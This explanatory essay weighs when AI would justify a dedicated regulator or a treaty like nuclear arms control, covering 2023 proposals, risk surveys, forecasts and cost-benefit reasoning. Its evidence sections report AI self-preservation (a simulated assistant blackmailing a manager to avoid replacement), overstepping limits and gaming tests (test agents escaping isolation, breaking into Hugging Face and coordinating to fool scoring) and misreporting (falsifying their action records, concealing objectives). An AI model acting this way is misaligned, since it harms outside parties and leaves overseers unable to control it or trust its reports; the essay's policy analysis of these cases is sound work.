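# When AI would justify a dedicated regulator or a treaty modelled on nuclear arms control

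## Where does the idea of a regulator or nuclear-style treaty for AI come from?

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, governments were working out what rules, if any, the new AI systems needed. The Economist's editorial *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence*, published that month, proposed that they tighten control in stages. Two of the later stages, a dedicated AI regulator and treaties like those on nuclear weapons, have remained part of the debate since.

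A dedicated regulator is a public body whose main task is to oversee AI. Existing agencies oversee AI only in their own fields. For example, a medicines agency oversees diagnostic software and a financial regulator oversees automated lending. Nuclear treaties are a form of arms control, which means agreements between states to limit the number, type, testing or use of weapons. A government can set up a regulator by passing a law, but a treaty requires other governments, including rivals, to agree and then comply.

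### What The Economist wrote

The Economist placed itself between two camps. Britain then favoured a light touch, with no new regulator. Some critics wanted governments to treat AI like medicines, with strict testing and pre-approval, meaning that a product or activity may not start until a regulator has found it acceptable. The Economist thought the light touch would probably fall short and recommended a ladder of measures:

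- Governments should begin by compelling developers to disclose how they train, run and monitor their systems, and by requiring inspections.
- Regulation could become tighter over time "if needed", and a dedicated regulator might then seem appropriate.
- Treaties between governments, similar to the nuclear ones, might also seem appropriate if plausible evidence of existential risk emerged.
- To watch for that risk, governments could form a body modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, which would also study AI safety and ethics.

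An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A disaster that killed millions of people would not count as existential if the world recovered from it.

The regulator and the treaties appear in the same sentence, separated by a semicolon. In the first half, a regulator "may then seem appropriate", where "then" refers to "if needed" in the previous sentence. The second half covers the treaties and ends with the condition about plausible evidence. The most natural reading is therefore that the evidence condition applies only to treaties, while the regulator is subject to a looser test of need. Some restatements apply the condition to both and replace "plausible" with "credible".

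Both changes make the condition harder to meet. The Economist compared AI with cars, planes and medicines, which have rules of their own although none of them threatens human survival. No transport or medicines regulator had to wait for evidence of existential risk, as an AI regulator would under the changed wording. The change from "plausible" to "credible" is smaller but still matters. Evidence is plausible if a reasonable person would take it seriously, while "credible" suggests evidence that such a person would believe, or at least evidence from a trustworthy source.

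The Economist also said only that treaties "may" seem appropriate once the evidence is there, so evidence alone might not be enough to justify one. It did not rule out a treaty on other grounds, such as a military danger well short of extinction.

### The statements of spring 2023

The leader began with questions from an open letter published a month earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest system and a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, including those of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and of Elon Musk. The signatories' worries included loss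 of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

The letter called for regulators "dedicated to AI" at once, along with tracking of large stocks of computing power, and made neither depend on evidence of danger. Instead, developers would have to supply evidence of safety. Work on powerful systems should go ahead only when there was well-justified confidence that the risks were manageable, and shared protocols should make the systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This reverses The Economist's condition. If nobody can show that a system is dangerous or that it is safe, there is no case yet for a treaty under The Economist's rule, but the work stops under the letter's. The letter did not propose a treaty, though it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Its examples of technologies that society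 had already halted came from biology, including human cloning, not from the nuclear field.

A US Senate subcommittee heard proposals for an AI regulator on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass set tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers, and independent experts to audit the results. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry's methods, called for a cabinet-level organisation, a safety review before any wide release like that of the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, and the power to recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular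 uses of AI, and pointed out that existing regulators had authority in their own domains.

Marcus's reasons were practical, because the risks were many, the field moved fast, and somebody had to supply technical expertise and coordinate the work. Those reasons did not depend on a risk of human extinction, though Altman's came closer to it. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for systems nobody had yet built, those approaching artificial general intelligence (usually understood as AI that can match people across most mental tasks), rather than for what models could do in 2023. Marcus wanted any product about to reach a hundred million people to be reviewed, so the hearing's two advocates of an agency differed over when it should start work. Altman's public position later shifted, and Fortune (2025) described his Senate testimony of May 2025 as "worlds away" from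 the earlier appearance.

The nuclear precedent came up when Senator Dick Durbin asked how an American agency could deal with AI from abroad. Marcus, who had already suggested an international agency in an essay for The Economist, said that it would have to involve the whole world. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. Founded in 1957, the IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. It also uses accounting, monitoring and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

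Altman and two colleagues set out the idea six days later in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. OpenAI expected the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build it. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deploy their models. Its authority would begin at a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. Those resources are usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. OpenAI wanted no licences or audits of this kind below the threshold. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would then put it into law.

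OpenAI also called for action without waiting for plausible evidence, writing that "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive." In its scheme, duties start when a threshold is reached. The threshold is therefore a trigger, meaning a condition fixed in advance that brings a rule or treaty duty into force when it is met. The Economist's "plausible evidence" could become a trigger only if governments first wrote down what would count.

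An agency like the IAEA also has a narrower purpose than nuclear treaties in general. Its inspections serve non-proliferation, which means stopping more states or groups from acquiring a weapon, and they don't limit the arsenals of states that already have one. Another of OpenAI's suggestions, that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, was closer to arms control because it would restrict the developers already ahead.

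In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI), according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the new name covers whatever US law already defines as AI, so it could include a spam filter. A treaty that used the official American definition would therefore apply to the whole industry, rather than to the handful of projects that OpenAI's sense of superintelligence would cover.

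The nuclear comparison reached its widest audience on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but Meta's leaders did not. According to the preamble, reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice their concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to open up discussion.

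The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the one-sentence statement it announced. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war", and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the world had cooperated successfully against nuclear risks and now needed the same level of effort for AI. The signatories had endorsed only a ranking of priorities. The statement contains no probability, evidence or proposal for an institution. It does show that many experts, and the people running the leading laboratories, took the danger seriously enough to sign it. On a generous reading, their signatures make the risk plausible, but they do not explain how the catastrophe would happen.

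In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, as Voice of America reported. Chatham House, a London research institute, published a rebuttal within the month. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. They argued that nuclear weapons were different because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown their destructive power before the IAEA was founded. They accepted that the wider fears about AI deserved careful study as evidence emerged, but warned that moving too fast to control the technology could do harm.

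"Hard scientific" is a third standard, well above "plausible" and probably above "credible". The disagreement in 2023 was partly about the facts, but much of it was about which standard should apply. Afina and Lewis also doubted that verification could work for AI as it does for nuclear material. Verification means collecting and judging information to establish whether parties are keeping an agreement. The spread of what they called open-source AI increased their doubt. The narrower term is "open-weight model", which means a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

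They rejected the nuclear model, but in the same article they were ready to accept something close to a dedicated regulator, even without any evidence of existential risk. For AI products, they suggested something like the FDA, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments. For the international level, they looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments and has no inspectors.

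On the day of the one-sentence statement, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, called the risk real, small and possibly growing in *Can regulation stop artificial intelligence wiping out humanity?*, but thought OpenAI's remedy inadequate. He argued that nobody had a settled idea of what superintelligence was, so regulators could not specify what a capability threshold should measure. A threshold based on computing power would become outdated, because laptops would eventually match today's leading supercomputer.

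### Three tests

Payne believed in the danger but doubted the proposed institution, while Afina and Lewis wanted new oversight despite doubting the evidence. These positions are hard to place on a single scale from relaxed to alarmed, so it is easier to split The Economist's claim into three questions and ask each one separately about the regulator and the treaty: whether there is enough evidence, whether weaker measures fall short, and whether the proposed institution can work.

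The amount of evidence needed depends on what it has to justify. Ordinary harms may be enough to justify a regulator if they are serious and call for specialist knowledge. The treaty in The Economist's sentence needs evidence of existential risk, and the proposal includes a CERN-like body because somebody has to look for that evidence. The pause letter's signatories would object to this approach, because they would ask developers to show that AI is safe before asking anyone to show that it is dangerous.

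Montgomery's point about existing regulators is the natural objection to creating a new one. If current agencies can handle AI in medicine, lending and elections, a new body adds cost and may delay action. Senator Chris Coons replied at the hearing that those agencies were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. That may be as much an argument for strengthening them as for creating another. A treaty has a longer list of weaker alternatives, including national law, voluntary commitments by companies, and confidence-building measures. These measures are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or an incident notice, that let rivals know more about each other without limiting what they do. OpenAI's own sequence put companies first, countries second and the international agency last.

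Even if AI poses a grave danger, a regulator or treaty may not be able to contain it. A regulator has to define what it licenses and find people able to judge it. Hirono said that she could not envision a licensing scheme for so vast a technology. When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend others. A treaty has to be verifiable and acceptable to states that distrust one another. Altman thought international standards could work because a few firms make the advanced chips and the United States has power over the companies involved. Payne thought they would not work because computing power is less scarce and harder to track than uranium ore, and because the more a state believes in superintelligence, the more it stands to gain by cheating.

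## What would count as credible evidence of existential risk from AI?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that AI has no record comparable to those used to estimate other risks, since nothing like human extinction through AI has ever happened. In their examples, an insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of earlier accidents, and scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike large enough to cause a global catastrophe by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed.

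Applying The Economist's condition therefore means relying on indirect evidence. The main kinds are theoretical arguments, surveys of experts, forecasts, tests of what AI models can do, experiments on how they behave, and real incidents.

### The theoretical argument

AI could contribute to extinction in several ways. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) sorts them into loss of control, competitive pressures, failures within organisations, and malicious use, such as a terrorist group designing a pandemic with AI's help. Most of the argument has been about loss of control. The usual case for it has four steps:

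1. Developers build AI systems that outperform people at the skills that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. Training leaves some of these systems with goals that their developers did not intend, and nobody notices in time.
3. The systems try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal.
4. They succeed, and people cannot regain control.

The third step is the least intuitive. A system can't finish its task if people switch it off, so a capable system might resist shutdown whatever its task, even without hating people or wanting to live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others call this instrumental convergence.

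An argument like this can establish that a catastrophe is possible, and researchers can use it to decide which warning signs to look for, but it doesn't supply a probability. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all four is about 41%. At 30% per step, it is below 1%. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore lead to a fifty-fold difference in the final estimate, and published estimates differ by that much and more.

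### Surveys of AI researchers

The Economist's editorial cited a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The 738 respondents had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts asked them how good or bad it would be for humanity to have "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". That low median does not show how deeply divided the respondents were, since 48% put the chance at 10% or more and 25% put it at zero.

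AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that 38% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Each participant also answered one of three more direct questions, and 1,321 of them estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

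A different group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of the same outcome through human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. The difference probably comes from the wording, which drew attention to a specific danger. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, found an even larger effect in research published in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the institute asked people for a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when it asked for odds of one in some number.

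Survey results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Before a Harvard University event on existential risk, the audience gave a median answer in the 40–60% range to nearly the same question the 1,321 researchers had answered, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Many had presumably come because the subject already worried them.

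*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) It is unclear whether the arguments persuade those who study them or whether people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

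Surveys can show that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, including many with no connection to safety campaigns, but not that the concern is correct. Advocates sometimes overstate how common it is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, describes a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe, and cites the 38% figure in support. But that figure means 62% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%.

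The quoted figures are also getting old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". In 2026 researchers asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and the models' estimates centred on 10%. These estimates are hardly independent, since language models learn from human writing, including discussion of the surveys.

### Forecasting panels

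Forecasters are held to stricter standards than survey respondents because they answer questions with fixed dates, explain their reasoning and often earn rewards for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 89 subject experts took part, along with 80 "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics.

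The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and another quarter giving 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds, even though they had months to persuade one another and money at stake.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study that brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical of the danger, to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer, but one of the best candidates would have closed only about 5% of the gap. Much of the disagreement came from broader views,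 such as how quickly societies change and how well people respond to danger. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar events have happened, which in this case is never, while AI researchers are more likely to start from what the technology might soon do.

The forecasting record so far doesn't justify trusting either experts or superforecasters over the other. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had performed about equally well overall. Accuracy over three years may also be weak evidence of accuracy over eighty. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says it plans to examine that link as questions about 2030 resolve.

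The newest figures come from a panel that the institute surveys regularly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked about an AI-related catastrophe, not necessarily an existential one, that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
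|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times higher under rapid progress, so some of the disagreement about risk may be disagreement about how fast AI will advance. It is unclear how likely the experts think rapid progress is. In an earlier round, the institute asked panellists to predict which scenario their colleagues would eventually say had come true. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute first reported these answers as the probability of each scenario, then corrected the wording after critics objected, as a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* records.

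Experts and superforecasters now agree closely about the risk of AI disasters smaller than extinction. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. There is no comparable new result on extinction, so it is unclear whether the gap between the two groups in 2022 has narrowed.

Individual estimates from inside the industry are higher, but they differ in time frame and assumptions, so averaging them would mix answers to different questions. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from that autumn. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years,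 assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

### Tests and experiments

Tests of models provide evidence about particular steps in the theoretical argument. Capability tests address the first step by measuring whether a model can do something dangerous when asked. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic tests its models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has examined whether these models can copy themselves to other computers, one of the tests Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023. In December 2025 it reported that the best models' success rate on such tasks had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%.

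Passing a test shows that a model can perform a task under test conditions, which are usually simpler than the real world. Real systems, for example, have defenders who notice intrusions and respond. Failing doesn't show that the model can't perform the task, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. Even a model that can copy itself may never try unless somebody tells it to.

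Behavioural experiments address the second and third steps by putting a model in a situation and observing what it chooses. In 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which a model, acting as a company's email assistant, blackmailed a manager who planned to replace it. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to reach its goal. The result shows that a model can choose a harmful way to avoid replacement, but it does not measure how often models would face such a choice in ordinary use.

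Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently elsewhere, and one that misbehaves in an implausible scenario may be treating it as fiction. This problem will make both good and bad results harder to trust as models improve. Incidents outside planned experiments are valuable partly because this problem affects them less.

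### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, and each was supposed to work in isolation.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack. Many had received tasks that mistakes in the test made impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the scoring software.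 METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This establishes that agents escaped an environment that one of the world's leading AI companies had built to contain them, and damaged the security of another company. It also establishes that agents can cooperate on a large scale without being asked. They divided up work, and some risked their own scores on experiments to gain information for the rest. They joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

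This behaviour fits the third step of the theoretical argument. The agents sought unauthorised access because it would help them reach their assigned goal. That goal, a good test score, was harmless, but the argument does not depend on harmful goals.

The fourth step has much less support. An irreversible catastrophe would require agents that could keep operating while people tried to stop them and do lasting damage across the world. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR did not know why so many had ended together, so the incident offers little evidence about whether people could have stopped agents that resisted. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents were trying to survive beyond the test or take control of anything unrelated to it.

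METR's investigation had limits. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and the investigation did not cover a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said that the text noted any removal important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed to matters that the company still had not disclosed.

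In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Recorded Future, a security company, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* that the incident should alert security managers, but not for the reasons OpenAI gave. Both could be right. Better precautions might have prevented the break-in, but it still revealed how agents may behave once precautions fail.

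Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. The cases show that containment has failed at Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but they add no evidence about cooperation or concealment.

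### A warning to shareholders

Anthropic made that disclosure in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 for its public share sale. It also warned investors there that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The concern existed even "within our organization", according to passages quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

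A company's warning to potential investors that its technology could threaten humanity is less significant than it might seem. US law requires companies to describe what could make their shares a risky investment, and these disclosures also protect them against lawsuits. Ervine (2026), in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, a blog post on securities law, explained both purposes months before the filing, but questioned who could sue after human extinction. A company can get into legal trouble for omitting a danger, but rarely for mentioning one that never materialises, so it has reason to include even remote possibilities. It does not have to say how probable they are.

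Anthropic's public image gives it another reason, because its safety-mindedness helps it attract business customers. Ortutay describes the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as in some ways the company's main selling point. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, observes that the prospectus treats harms to society as possible costs to Anthropic, which is different from measuring what society could lose.

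The existential warning therefore adds little to what the company's leaders had already said. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. The more specific statements in the prospectus are better evidence, because others can check them and a false one could bring legal liability. Besides the four unauthorised intrusions, Anthropic disclosed that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It also said that models had become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline".

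### The sceptics' case

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify a particular probability of extinction from AI well enough for a government to act on it, though they do not claim the risk is zero. No past cases resemble extinction through AI, so a forecaster cannot base an estimate on them. A reliable model could replace past cases, as physics does for asteroids, but nobody has such a model of technological progress and government. The forecaster's own track record is the remaining basis for trusting an estimate, and they argue that no record could be long enough to justify that trust.

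A good record on elections or wars cannot show whether a forecaster's 1% for extinction should have been far lower. One thought experiment illustrates this with two forecasters. Forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events, and by very little on each. When G's minimum is ε, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, two standard measures of accuracy. With ε at 0.01, that is about a hundred million forecasts under the first measure and a trillion under the second.

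Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think governments should instead choose policies that would be useful even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They suspect that published estimates of the risk are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

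Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies that transform society, as electricity and the internet did. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they think this will not require drastic policies. They expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations adapt slowly, which would leave time to correct mistakes.

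Other sceptics object that claims of existential risk cannot be refuted. If a prediction of extinction has no date, each year of survival is consistent with a disaster later. A long list of worried experts does not solve the problem. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* calls counting experts a poor substitute for rigorous, evidence-based decisions, because the experts may all share the same biases.

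*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to make disagreements precise. Words such as "negligible" also express an estimate, only less clearly. The reply points out that governments already have to judge unprecedented dangers such as nuclear escalation, and that changes in a forecast can be informative. Metaculus's probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This is a good defence of forecasting in general, but it doesn't answer the argument about F and G, because the Ukraine forecast concerned a fairly likely event whose outcome was known within months.

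Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A more persuasive reply is that if the evidence is too weak to support a probability of existential risk, it is also too weak to support much confidence in their claim. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, argues that their view underestimates how much superintelligent AI could change, but this argument will convince only readers who already expect superintelligence, which is one of the points in dispute.

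The charge that the claims cannot be refuted applies more to the final prediction than to the steps leading to it. Researchers can test whether agents seek unauthorised access, resist shutdown or conceal their actions. If increasingly capable models stopped doing these things, even in situations that they could not recognise as tests, the case for existential risk would weaken. It would be much stronger if agents kept operating despite determined attempts to stop them. The incidents of 2026 fall between these cases. They make it harder to assume that AI will remain an obedient tool, but they also involved failures of isolation and monitoring, the kind of problem that Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary measures to fix.

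### Who could judge the evidence?

Governments need a body they trust to weigh this evidence, and several bodies already do part of that work. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the closest existing equivalent to the climate panel that Afina and Lewis recommended. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. They concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Bengio has publicly put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, so sceptics may doubt his neutrality, although the report also presents the views of experts who consider loss of control implausible.

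The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments, and they summarize existing research each year without recommending policies. Almost every country belongs to the General Assembly, so the panel's findings could be more widely accepted than those of any national body. However, the United States voted against appointing the panel's first members in February 2026.

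Neither body runs its own tests of frontier models. National institutes do, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but a rival government may not trust their conclusions.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR said outside investigators need to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR initially had two days at OpenAI, and could fill gaps in its evidence only because the company invited it back twice.

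## How strong must the evidence be before governments act?

How strong the evidence must be depends on what a government plans to do. Homeowners insure against fire even though the chance of one in any year is well below 1%, because the premium is small and the loss would be ruinous. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is a serious harm. Measures against AI risk that impose little burden, such as a duty to report incidents, are like fire insurance in that they can be justified even if the danger is unlikely. A treaty that stopped companies from training more capable models would need stronger evidence, because it could do a lot of damage even if the danger did not exist.

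### The decision rule

Cost-benefit analysis turns this into a formula. A measure is worth adopting if

Δp × L > C + R

Here Δp is the amount by which the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss a catastrophe would cause, C is the cost of the measure, and R is the expected loss from any new risks it creates.

The formula uses the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, not the probability itself. A treaty that cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5% may be worth a great deal, while one that leaves a 20% chance unchanged is worthless. Governments therefore need evidence about the remedy as well as the danger, but The Economist's condition covers only the danger.

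In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones finds that the best level of spending on AI safety depends heavily on how large the risk is and how well spending reduces it. He assumes that AI development goes ahead. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. If the risk is 0.1% instead, or if spending is only a fifth as effective, the best policy is to spend nothing. So someone who fears AI but doubts that money can make it safer should reach the same conclusion as someone who thinks the danger is tiny.

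Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. These results depend on ranges that Jones chose rather than measured, so they can't establish how much a government should spend.

### A treaty costing 1% of world output

Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty limiting AI development costs 1% of world output for ten years, and that the catastrophe it guards against would kill all eight billion people. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the treaty would cost about $12 trillion.

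The calculation also needs a value per life. Governments derive one from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death by a small amount. US agencies use about $10 million, and Jones puts the value at between 120 and 180 years of average consumption, depending on how far in the future the deaths would occur. Applied to average private consumption worldwide, roughly $8,000 a year, that ratio gives $1 million to $1.4 million. At $1 million per life, the loss is $8,000 trillion, and the treaty breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by

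$12 trillion ÷ $8,000 trillion = 0.15 percentage points

The break-even figure is about 0.1 points at $1.4 million per life and 0.2 points at $750,000.

To be worth its cost, the treaty has to prevent extinction in one or two out of every thousand possible futures. If the risk is 3%, the median estimate of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the treaty has to remove about a twentieth of that risk. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it has to remove two-fifths. At 0.12%, the sceptics' figure in the later study of disagreement, even a treaty that eliminated the risk would not be worth its cost.

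The assumed cost may be too low. If the treaty cost 5% of output because it delayed new medicines and faster growth, the break-even figure would rise to 0.75 points.

Enforcing a treaty could also lead to war, and a world body strong enough to control AI everywhere might become a tyranny. If the treaty adds one percentage point to the chance of a war that kills 800 million people, the expected loss is $8 trillion. If it also adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a permanent world tyranny, and such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction, the expected loss rises by another $8 trillion.

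| Treaty | Direct cost | Expected cost of added risks | Break-even fall in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added risks | $12 trillion | None | 0.15 points |
| Adds risk of war | $12 trillion | $8 trillion | 0.25 points |
| Adds risk of war and tyranny | $12 trillion | $16 trillion | 0.35 points |

If the treaty adds even small risks, the benefit it has to deliver can more than double. A treaty that ended a military race over AI might instead make war less likely, which would lower the benefit required.

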